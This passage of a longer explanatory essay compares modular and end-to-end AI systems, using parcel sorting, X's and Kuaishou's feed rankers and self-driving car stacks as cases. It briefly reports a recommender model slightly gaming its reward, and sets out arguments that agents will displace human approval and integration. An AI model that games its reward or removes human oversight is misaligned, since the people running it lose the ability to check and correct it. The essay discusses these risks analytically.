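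The pattern is impressive, but it applies less directly to the depot because Sutton's examples concern knowledge of a subject, such as what makes a good chess move. Engineers who train an address reader on a million photographs have followed his advice within that part. Their decision to have an address reader also draws on human knowledge, about how delivery works. It is reasonable to extend the lesson to that decision, but his examples do not test it. His games also had a clear score and experience that was easy to generate. A Go program can play itself as often as its owners can pay for, but no amount of computing power can supply records of accidents that have not happened, which is why the sample-complexity argument applies to rare failures.

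### How large the natural units are

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than the services' inner workings. He thought they disagreed about whether efficiency favours a few large "lumps", each covering so many tasks that breaking it up would be very wasteful.

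Hanson compared this with an old question about how large companies would grow. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a handful of giant firms, but most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists have found that a firm tends to gain from producing something itself instead of buying it when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient.

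The same test gives sensible results at the depot. If the address reader only has to output a line of address text, the contract is simple, and the depot could buy the reader from another company. The contract becomes harder to write if the van rule also needs the reader's uncertainty, the other possible streets and the ways the smudge might have caused an error. At some point it is easier to train the two parts together.

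Hanson thought that people who worry about AI, like beginners in software, overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without internal structure. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need more. This is a useful point, but it leaves open who would design the structure. Ngo also expected structure, but thought that training would produce it and that people might not understand it. The comparison with firms is also weak, because large firms are hard to run partly because managers have limited time and attention, and it is not obvious that a larger neural network would have a similar problem.

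General ability might also come from many coordinated agents, none of them large. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, is about this possibility. Such a group would spread the work across systems, as Drexler's services would, but if the agents decided among themselves who did what, people would have little part in combining their work.

### Tools that become agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers an older proposal that AI should only give information and leave the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky had used Google Maps as an example of such a tool, because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Branwen argued that users will abandon such tools for agents, which act on their own, because agents are worth more to their owners and will also become more intelligent.

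The economic argument starts from the time people take. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time a process needs, and the software becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In Branwen's example, a person causes half the delay in a stock-trading system, so faster software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the person doesn't face this limit. Branwen also pointed to a form of chess in which people play with computer assistance. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opponent's program could exploit.

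The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the depot wants to find the weight, between 0 and 100 kg, at which a sorting arm starts to drop parcels. Testing parcels of random weights would take on the order of 1,000 trials to find it to within 0.1 kg. A system that picks each weight can test 50 kg, then 25 or 75, halving the range each time, and finish in 10 trials. Branwen extended the argument to choosing how long to compute, which training settings to use and how to design the network. He accepted that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay them.

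Some of the research Branwen cited on programs that design networks and training rules also appears in Drexler's report. Branwen thought these programs showed agency spreading through every level of AI, while Drexler saw them as development services, each with a bounded task. Both descriptions fit, and in both, people make fewer of the design decisions, which is what matters for integration. Drexler's services can include agents, and an agent can still call a model with a limited task, such as an address reader. Branwen's argument therefore casts more doubt on continued human control of the assembly than on the continued use of limited tasks.

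Drexler agreed that competition would push people to hand tactical decisions to AI systems where speed matters, in markets and on battlefields. But he thought people could keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and speed is less important, by evaluating an AI system's advice before acting on it. Ngo doubted that this would last, because there would be no reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on the advice.

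Checking takes time even when speed is not critical. Peter McCluskey, in a review that Hanson quotes, imagined a project to cure cancer in which people approve each narrower goal. He thought the checks might delay cures by hours or perhaps by months, and he found the example "unsettling" because it came close to a strong incentive for using an agent. The chess evidence supports Branwen and Ngo where results are quick and clear, but a company that replaced its chief executive might wait years to learn whether that was a mistake.

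### Supervising the process or the outcome

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. At the other, developers train the whole system on its final results. Ought saw the two approaches as competing and thought either could prevail.

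Ought's example of a process is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combines the rest. A reader trusts the answer because each step makes sense, and doesn't need to have seen how earlier answers turned out. A developer could train a separate model for each step on human demonstrations, or train one network to go from questions to answers that users rate highly. Systems in between are common. OpenAI's WebGPT, for instance, kept the separate steps but learned its search queries from the ratings of its final answers.

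Ought also placed Drexler's services in between, since each has a clear role in the larger system but learns from its own results. The depot's original pipeline belongs there too, because people decided that reading the address should be a separate step, but nobody supervises how the address reader recognises a letter.

Ought preferred to supervise the process for two reasons. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to train on. A capable system trained on a measure of success may also learn to game the measure, the problem Goodhart's law describes.

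Ought also claimed that each approach tends to reinforce itself. Suppose the depot uses its records of late parcels to adjust the time predictor slightly. Fewer parcels arrive late, so the engineers allow a larger adjustment the next month. After a year the predictor's figures no longer correspond to minutes, nobody can check or replace the part separately, and lateness is the only measure left to improve. A process-based system might reinforce itself by having one part propose and justify each change and another reject any change that blurred a component's role, even if results improved. Ought admitted that this tendency looked much weaker. It would protect only the individual system, and it assumes a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that do not.

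Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, asked why anyone maintaining such a system would install that safeguard. In any deployment, the maintainers would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for the outcome. Another commenter answered that they have a selfish reason not to, because a system trained on outcomes alone may fail when conditions change, and nobody will know why. That is a real reason, but the maintainers would have to weigh it against a gain they can measure today.

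Vendrov thought modular systems could still prevail by being cheaper. A robot arm could use one custom network trained to turn camera images into movement, or a general vision network joined to a general action network through a shared description of objects. Suppose the two general networks together cost 1,000 units to train and 10 more to adapt to each product, while a custom network costs 100 per product. For five products, the custom networks are cheaper, at 500 units against 1,050. For 100 products, they cost 10,000 units and the general networks cost 2,000. Vendrov noted that this advantage depends on training costing more than running the finished system. The saving also comes from reusing broad parts, so it supports separate components better than narrow ones.

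### What each view predicts

These forecasts differ enough that developers' choices can count for or against them:

- If Drexler is right, new products will go on combining parts with distinct tasks even as AI takes over more of AI development, and people will mostly describe tasks and judge results.
- Shah's view implies a sequence: structured systems arrive first in each field, and end-to-end systems overtake them as computing power grows.
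- On Ngo's account, interfaces that people can read will cost performance, developers will drop them where competition is strong, and services that need similar abilities will merge.
- Hanson's comparison with firms suggests that parts will merge where they need tight coordination and their interface is hard to specify. Elsewhere they will stay separate, often with different suppliers.
- Branwen would expect human approval to disappear first where it slows things down most, and to last longest where regulation or the fear of disaster protects it.
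- Sutton's pattern would appear as hand-designed structure that helps at first, then stops helping, and loses to methods that use more computing power.
- If Ought is right about how the approaches reinforce themselves, developers who start training on final outcomes will rarely go back. Step-by-step supervision will do best where outcomes are slow or unavailable.
- Vendrov's cost argument predicts that modular systems will survive where many products can share the same trained parts.
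- If general capability comes from coordinated agents, groups of them will manage a broad range of work before any single agent can.

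## Social media feeds

Social media companies have more training data than almost anyone, and their users react within seconds. Yet a team at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou wrote in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that recommendation systems still relied on a chain of separate stages. This suggests that scarce outcomes are not the main reason for splitting the work, because feeds should otherwise have been among the first systems to stop. The team built a single model to replace the chain, and Kuaishou was soon using it for about a quarter of requests.

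The social network X, formerly Twitter, has changed its feed less radically. It has replaced much of the older system with one large model but kept the stages and a long list of combination weights.

### From millions of posts to a few dozen

A feed has to pick a few dozen posts out of millions in well under a second, so engineers filter in stages. Models that need little compute narrow the pool first, and models that need more compute then choose from the posts that remain.

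The crudest stage, retrieval, collects candidate posts. According to X's documentation for its "For You" feed (2026), a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix uses one network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to turn each post into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a match score. For example, a user with the list (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a football post at (0.8, 0.2) but only 0.18 with a recipe at (0.1, 0.9). X can prepare the posts' lists in advance, which makes the search fast, but a short list of numbers can't hold everything about a post that might matter to a particular user.

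Many systems then use a small model to reduce the number of candidates, a stage called pre-ranking. X's published code for the older Twitter feed includes a "light ranker", which ranks posts in the search index, and a "heavy ranker", a neural network that scores the remaining candidates.

The ranking model looks at the user's history and a candidate post, and predicts several actions at once. It might give a 24% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a tiny chance that the user reports the post. These are narrow objectives, and engineers can check each prediction against what users actually do. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into one score:

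score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The w's are combination weights, like the 30 in the depot's van rule. Posts with the highest scores go into the feed, after some filtering and adjustment. X narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and gives the user 35 of them, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the company's code with the help of AI. The other 15 are spares, because some of the checks on what X may show come after ranking.

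### What a weight decides

Twitter published its weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a certain kind of profile click. ernests' *Engagement Weight Calculator* uses the same figures for likes and replies. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary from New York University's CSMaP, instead relayed a claim that a reply was worth 27 retweets. That figure may come from an earlier set of weights, which Landian News reported Twitter had replaced, or it may be a slip, since a reply's listed weight is 27 times that of a like.

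Suppose the ranking model has to score a photo of a dog and a complaint about parking. The photo will get more likes, while the complaint is more likely to start an argument.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.285 | 0.20 |
| Parking complaint | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.435 | 0.18 |

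With the 2023 weights, the complaint ranks well ahead of the photo. If the reply weight is 5, the figure X published in August 2026, the photo ranks first. The posts tie at 0.21 when the reply weight is 6, and the complaint ranks first at any higher weight.

The predictions are the same in both cases, so X could not find out which order is better by making them more accurate. Somebody has to decide how much replies, including insults, are worth compared with likes.

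YouTube and Facebook have made the same kind of decision. YouTube's model predicted several measures of engagement and satisfaction, and its engineers combined them using weights they tuned by hand (*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, 2019). In 2017, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By late 2020 it had cut the angry face's weight to zero, the Washington Post reported from internal documents.

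Companies also change which predictions they include in the sum. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised Twitter for apparently leaving out predictions of whether a user would pause on a post, because people stare at trashy content they would never share. It also warned that platforms change their weights frequently. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

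### What X removed from its feed and what it kept

X published code for its rebuilt feed on 20 January 2026, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026), and updated it on 15 May and 13 August. In both the January and May documentation, X claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

A feature in this sense is an input that engineers design because they think it will help the model. The older Twitter feed used many, including a count of how many of the accounts a user followed had liked posts by a given author. Another service calculated each user's reputation from the network of accounts, the way early web search ranked pages. The new ranking model is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and X adapted it from its language model Grok-1. It receives the user's history of likes, replies and other actions,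 and learns for itself what they imply.

The claim is plausible as a description of how the ranking model judges relevance, and the change is real, since training now does work that teams of engineers used to do. But the claim covers much less of the feed than it seems to. Retrieval is still a separate stage, and one of its sources, SimClusters, which sorts users into communities, comes from the old Twitter code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August release, lists SimClusters alongside Phoenix as a way of finding posts from outside the user's circle.

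The May documentation also lists ten filters that run before scoring and two that run after selection. Most are simple rules that few people would want a network to learn, such as dropping duplicates and respecting the user's muted words. Others reflect policy. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that 26 checks apply only to posts from accounts the user does not follow. Some of these checks use spam detectors that catch as much as possible but raise more false alarms. X evidently considers it worse to wrongly hide a post from someone who follows the account than from someone who does not. Another filter, for Brazil's 2026 elections, has the relevant law quoted above it in the code.

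The weighted sum also remains. In January and May, outsiders could see the formula but not the numbers. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, noted that the weightings seemed to be missing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the production weights, which Antipov reported:

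| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

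Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a correcting note the next day. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.0234. The weights therefore partly correct for how common each action is, so comparing them directly gives a poor idea of what X values.

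X then adjusts the total. To stop one person from filling the feed, it multiplies the score of an author's posts by a factor that falls with each further appearance:

factor = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

Here n is the number of that author's posts already counted. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explained these two steps from the earlier code using only example figures, such as 70% for accounts the user does not follow. Either step could change the order in the example. The dog photo's score of 0.20 narrowly beats the parking complaint's 0.18, but it drops to 0.15 if the photo comes from an account the user does not follow, or to 0.125 if it is the author's second post.

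Two further rules favour particular authors. X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. If two people follow each other, X also adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If the dog photo and the parking complaint had both come from mutual contacts, they would score 0.35 and 0.63, and the complaint would again rank above the photo. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes this as a bet on conversation, since the bonus does little for a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

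X's engineers now seem to rely less on guesses about what predicts behaviour, but they have no fewer choices to make about which behaviour to reward. The May documentation lists 15 predicted actions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code, each with its own weight. Adding a prediction is easy when a network already predicts many things well, but engineers must then decide how much each new one should count.

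The evidence for all this comes from X itself. X let outside specialists review the code before releasing it, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's head of product, telling TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems themselves and that X would consider changes they proposed. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can confirm that its servers use the published version.

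### One model that generates the recommendations

Kuaishou's team had two main complaints about the pipeline it wanted to replace. The first was that its stages conflicted. The company had hundreds of goals for users, creators and the platform, and engineers had added them at different stages over the years. Even stages with similar goals used models of different sizes and designs, so retrieval could discard a video that the ranker would have put first. Fixing one problem often caused another, and patches accumulated.

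The other complaint was wasted computing power. More than half of the computing resources for serving recommendations went to moving and storing data, and the ranking model used only 11.2% of its chips' processing power while serving users.

OneRec recommends videos one token at a time, much as a language model writes. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OneRec describes each video with a code of three tokens, ordered from coarse to fine. Giving each video its own token was impractical because Kuaishou has billions of videos and keeps getting more.

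To make the codes, a model that handles images and text turns the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five of its frames into lists of numbers. Training moves the lists of two videos closer together if the same people tend to like both. It also makes the lists keep enough information to reproduce the caption, so that they still reflect the video's content.

The tokeniser then rounds off each list in three steps. Suppose a video's list were just the number 47, and the first set of reference points were 0, 50 and 100. The nearest is 50, which leaves −3. If the second set is −4, 0 and 4, the nearest to −3 is −4, which leaves 1. If the third set is −1, 0 and 1, the nearest is 1, which leaves nothing. The video's code is (50, −4, 1), which adds up to 47. Videos that share a first token are broadly alike, and those that also share the second are more alike. Real lists are much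 longer, but the procedure is the same. With 8,192 reference points at each step, there are about 550 billion possible codes.

OneRec has an encoder, which processes the user's history, and a decoder, which generates codes one token at a time. The probability of a video with tokens s₁, s₂ and s₃ is:

P(video | user) = P(s₁ | user) × P(s₂ | s₁, user) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, user)

After each token, the software keeps the most probable unfinished codes and continues from those. In production it generates 512 candidates and looks up the matching videos. The same network therefore handles retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking, and all of its parameters are trained together. However, it generates each video's code separately rather than planning the feed as a whole.

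OneRec goes much further than X in merging the stages, but it openly relies on engineers to choose what its encoder receives. They gave it basic facts about the user, the last 20 videos, 256 videos the user responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. For each video they added details such as the author, the length and how long the user watched. The full set raised the team's overall preference score by 28.88% compared with a version that received only the identities of the 256 videos.

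### How Kuaishou composes the reward

OneRec first learns to predict videos from records of what users have watched. Because the old pipeline chose those videos, this mostly teaches the model to imitate the system it should replace. The team used reinforcement learning to overcome this limit. For each user in a sample, OneRec generates 512 videos, and a separate reward model scores them. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate the videos that scored above the average for that user and less likely to generate the others. If three videos had rewards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their standardised scores would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and those scores would set the direction and strength of the adjustment.

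The reward has three parts, and Kuaishou's engineers chose all of them. The main one is a preference score, which replaces the traditional weighted sum. The team objected that tuning such a sum by hand was inaccurate and treated all users alike. It trained a network to output a single number, p, from what it knows about a user and a video. The objective asks p to predict every action at once:

loss = w₁ × loss(p, click) + w₂ × loss(p, like) + w₃ × loss(p, long view) + …

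Each term is small when p is close to 1 and the user took the action, or close to 0 and the user did not. No single number can predict actions as different as a click and a like, so p has to be a compromise. If the true probabilities for a particular user and video are q₁, q₂ and so on, the p with the lowest expected loss is:

p = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

This is the old weighted sum divided by a constant. With Twitter's 2023 weights for likes, reposts and replies, which add up to 15, the dog photo would get 0.285 / 15 = 0.019 and the parking complaint 0.435 / 15 = 0.029, so the order would stay the same. A real network will only approximate this, perhaps differently for different users. But if it works as intended, the weights are the same for everyone, and the personal part of the score comes from the probabilities.

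People still set those weights. The team adjusted them to favour particular objectives, aiming for a score that better distinguished videos that received each action from those that did not, across all the objectives. This gives the engineers something to measure, which X's published formula does not. They still have to choose which actions to include and accept that doing well on all of them is the right aim.

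The second part of the reward deals with a technical fault. Most possible codes do not belong to any video, and after reinforcement learning more than half of the codes OneRec generated were invalid. The team began to reward valid codes. When it applied this reward only to the model's five most probable outputs, those soon became 100% valid, but the valid share of all outputs rose and then fell. Applying the reward to five randomly chosen outputs instead brought the overall share to 95%. The change also increased time spent in the app by 0.13%.

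The third part covers the company's other interests. OneRec recommended more videos from content farms, accounts that recycle and clip other people's material, unless a separate filter removed them afterwards. The engineers set a target share of the feed for these videos and, when the share rose above it, multiplied the videos' reward by a factor between 0 and 1. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.59%, while time in the app and watch time stayed stable. In the pipeline, engineers would have had to add a rule at one of the stages, and perhaps more rules to deal with its side effects. With OneRec, the engineers still chose the target share, but they only had to change the reward and let training adjust the recommendations.

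The team also tried a simpler reward, the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. In one test with 128 candidates, reinforcement learning on this reward raised the gain in watch time over the old system from 4.61% to 5.22%. The number of videos viewed fell from 12.75% below the old system's to 15.06% below. The team did not consider this a sign of good recommendations. In another test, it noted slight gaming of the reward, consistent with Goodhart's law. Reinforcement learning on the preference score produced small gains in both watch time and videos viewed.

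### Live tests and costs

Kuaishou tested two versions of OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite, whose feeds together reach 400 million people a day. One version used the generative model alone. In the other, the reward model also scored the finished candidates and selected from among them. The changes are relative to the existing pipeline:

| Measure | Main app, model alone | Main app, with selection | Lite, model alone | Lite, with selection |
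|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant, so the model alone performed about as well as the pipeline on that measure. The team wrote that it had matched the whole system. That claim is fair if time in the app matters most, but users also liked, followed and commented less. The gains at the start of the team's report, 0.54% and 1.24%, came from the version with selection.

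The extra step is in effect a ranking stage. A second model, trained on several user actions with weights that engineers adjust, scores candidates and keeps the best. The best version of OneRec is therefore a hybrid rather than a purely end-to-end system, though it has two main components where the pipeline had many. Kuaishou had a good reason to keep the selection step, because it turned a tie into a clear win.

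The team put OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the pipeline's, even though it gave the recommendation model ten times as much computation. While serving users, OneRec used 28.8% of its chips' processing power, about 2.6 times the old ranking model's share. Eliminating communication and storage would halve the bill, and using the chips 2.6 times as well would then reduce it to about a fifth of the original. The rest of the saving must come from elsewhere, perhaps from running one main model in place of several. Even a cut to a fifth would give other companies a strong incentive to try the same thing.

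After the test, Kuaishou expanded OneRec to about 25% of requests in its two main feeds. In its local services business, where people buy from nearby shops and restaurants, OneRec increased the value of sales by 21.01% and the number of orders by 17.89%, and it took over all of the traffic. Kuaishou may have gone further there partly because sales are a clearer goal than a good video feed, although the team did not compare the two cases in this way.

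All of these results come from Kuaishou itself. The team reported small but significant gains in a seven-day measure of how long users stay active, of 0.05% and 0.08% for the version with selection. A week is a short time for judging a feed, since people might enjoy a new mix of videos for a few days and then tire of it. A test of several months would give better evidence of whether users were better served.

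### Who decides what a good feed is

With OneRec, engineers no longer have to decide how many videos retrieval should pass to a ranker, or repair a ranker after someone changes retrieval, because the system learns to do the work of both stages together. At X, training replaced the manual design of many inputs, but engineers still design the handoffs between stages. At both companies, people still decide how much a comment counts compared with a like, and how far to favour new creators or hold back content farms.

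Data about users can't settle most of these questions. Kuaishou can learn from it how much watch time it would lose by showing fewer recycled videos, but not whether the loss is worth accepting. The team called its reward system "very rudimentary" and saw it as the main thing to improve, so the engineers who used to patch stages may end up working on rewards.

Moving these choices into a reward makes them harder to trace. If X changes its reply weight from 5 to 6, the scores change as soon as the new setting takes effect, and anyone with the predictions can work out which posts will change rank. If Kuaishou changes a weight inside the preference score, it has to retrain the reward model, which then gradually changes OneRec. Except in the final selection step, an engineer can no longer explain why a user got a particular video by pointing to one term in a sum.

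Kuaishou could remove the weights by training OneRec directly on whether users come back over the following months. People would still choose that goal, but nobody would need to balance likes against comments. However, one video among thousands hardly affects whether someone returns, and the company would find out only long after the person watched it. Likes and comments arrive in seconds, so the company trains on those, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

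## Self-driving cars

Engineers who build self-driving cars mainly want to prevent serious crashes, which are so rare that even a large fleet provides few examples, whereas engineers who change a social media feed can learn within hours whether users liked more posts. If scarce outcomes favour giving separate models narrow objectives and combining them by human judgement, that practice should last longest in self-driving cars.

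Driving companies have moved a long way from training each part of the system separately. Tesla and the British company Wayve argue that a single network should handle everything from camera images to steering. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and belongs to Google's parent company, trains its main parts together but keeps some outputs that people can read and checks every planned movement separately. General Motors has chosen a similar design. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, argues for more separation than the others.

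### What the older stack passes from part to part

Engineers call the layers of a car's driving software its stack. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides the traditional stack into five stages:

| Stage | Job | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Takes readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Images, distances and speeds |
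| Perception | Finds objects and lanes in the readings | A list of objects, typically with a box and a label for each |
| Prediction | Estimates what other road users will do | Likely paths for each object |
| Planning | Chooses how the car should move over the next few seconds | A trajectory, meaning a series of positions and speeds |
| Control | Carries out the trajectory | Commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes |

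Programmers decided what the list would record about each object. For a vehicle, it might be the type, the speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Developers also split the stages further. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how one module detected pedestrians, another tracked cars and another detected when a light turned green. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

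The alternative is just as old. In 1989 a research vehicle called ALVINN used a small network, with 29 units in its middle layer, to turn a 30-by-32-unit camera image and laser readings directly into a steering direction. ALVINN could follow roads, but Kapse notes that it depended on varied, representative training data, and getting such data is still the main difficulty with the approach.

### A pedestrian behind a van

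Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, towards a parked van. A pedestrian is standing just beyond the van, and only her head and one shoulder are visible.

In the older stack, the perception part might give a 40% chance that the shape is a person. If the engineers have told it to report only objects above 50%, she does not appear on the list. If they have set the threshold at 30%, the list gains a box labelled "pedestrian", and the prediction part estimates a 5% chance that she will step out. The planner then weighs two trajectories. Slowing down removes the danger but costs three seconds. The engineers have decided that having to brake hard for a pedestrian is as bad as 100 seconds of delay, so:

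cost of continuing = 0.05 × 100 = 5

cost of slowing = 3

The planner slows down, and the control part applies the brakes gently. With the higher threshold, the person would have been missing from the planner's list. The planner cannot make up for such an omission, so it would have calculated no risk in continuing and passed the van at full speed. Afterwards, the engineers could read the list, see that the perception part had dropped her and lower the threshold, but the car would then also brake for more shadows and litter bins.

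An end-to-end system feeds the video into one network, which outputs steering and braking without first listing detected objects or applying a detection threshold. The network might react to evidence too weak to count as a detection, such as a pair of feet under a van, or it might slow down because human drivers in its training data usually did so on similar streets.

If the car doesn't slow down for a half-hidden pedestrian, the engineers have much less information about why. The network may have missed her, or it may have detected her and treated her as someone waiting to cross. They can retrain it with more examples of half-hidden pedestrians, but they will have to test the whole system to find out whether that solved the problem or caused another.

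### Why Tesla and Wayve chose a single network

Tesla used to build its software in explicit modules because they were easier to debug. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company found that "codifying human values was really difficult", and it replaced the old code with an end-to-end design.

The 100 in the planner's sum is hard to choose because the right number depends on the situation. A careful driver would use a higher number for a child than for an adult, and a higher one still if a ball had just rolled into the road. They would accept a little more risk if a lorry were following too closely to stop. Engineers could write a rule for each of these cases, but the rules would interact, and good drivers can rarely say what numbers they use. A network that learns from their driving can pick up the trade-offs without anyone writing them down.

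A car trained on human driving also picks up drivers' bad habits, such as rolling slowly through stop signs. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) reports that Elon Musk has said Tesla had to remove such examples from its training data. Someone therefore still has to decide that the car should stop fully, even though Tesla no longer has to write down the value of doing so. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who work at Mobileye, say that the hand-written code and its mistakes have moved from the car to the preparation of the data, where they may be harder to find. Similarly, engineers at Kuaishou stopped adjusting stages and started adjusting rewards.

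When Wayve started in 2017, it pitched an alternative to what its chief executive, Alex Kendall, called the classical robotics approach, in which engineers break the problem into components and build them largely by hand. Wayve trains one transformer for the whole driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities and conditions. Wayve and Tesla both expect simple designs to win as data and computing power grow, which is consistent with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

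A single network also costs less to develop at first. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Yoshida that companies can drop the staff who label objects and most of the programmers who connect modules. He thought this made the approach very attractive for getting the first 90% of the job working, but also dangerous.

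Wayve's system may be less uniform than the company's pitch implies. Wayve's diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company wrote about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use data from additional sensors. Understanding AI could not find out how these work but suspected that Wayve and Tesla play down the separate parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a radical break.

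### Mobileye's bias-variance argument

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz based their 2024 case for separate parts on a standard result in statistics:

total error = approximation error + generalisation error

Approximation error, or bias, arises when a system is too restricted to represent what matters. If the object list doesn't record which way a pedestrian is looking, the planner can't learn to use that information, however much data it is trained on. Generalisation error, or variance, arises when a system fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. A network that can use any pixel to decide when to brake might learn to slow down for vans of a particular colour, because the vans in its training videos happened to be on busy streets.

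Restricting a system tends to raise bias and lower variance. An object list therefore adds some bias, while an end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs enormous amounts of data to bring its variance down. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that a single network also has bias, since it has to fit on the car's computer, and that engineers can reduce the bias of a divided system by adding a part that bypasses the object list.

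They also suggest a compromise that is still end-to-end, in which developers train a network with two outputs, one for controlling the car and one for listing the objects around it. A tractor at the roadside usually does not affect how the car should drive, so a network trained only on driving learns little about tractors. Training it to list objects as well teaches it to recognise tractors long before one appears directly ahead. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspected that Tesla was doing this, because its cars display the objects around them and it had bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to produce correct answers for training.

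In their argument about how much data is needed, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use a target of one critical failure in 10 million hours of driving. According to public data at the time, Tesla's supervised software needed about one critical intervention every 300 miles, or roughly every 10 hours. They consider a company that has already reached one failure in a million hours, where the failures come from 1,000 different rare situations that each occur once in a billion hours. To improve tenfold, the company has to fix 900 of them. They estimate that this would take around three years, because a million cars that each drive an hour a day would encounter one such situation a day.

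On their own assumptions, it would take longer. As the company fixes situations, the rest turn up less often, and when 101 remain the fleet meets one only about every ten days. The expected total is:

1,000 × (1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

That is more than six years, but a fleet of ten million cars would need less than eight months. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the fleet as well as on the invented list of 1,000 situations. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare situations are distributed, and that the truth could be better or worse.

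Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) argues for the kind of system Mobileye sells and promotes the company's chips and driving products, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument. Engineers develop the system's perception, planning and control independently, several types of sensor back each other up, and a fixed set of safety rules does not have to be learned from data.

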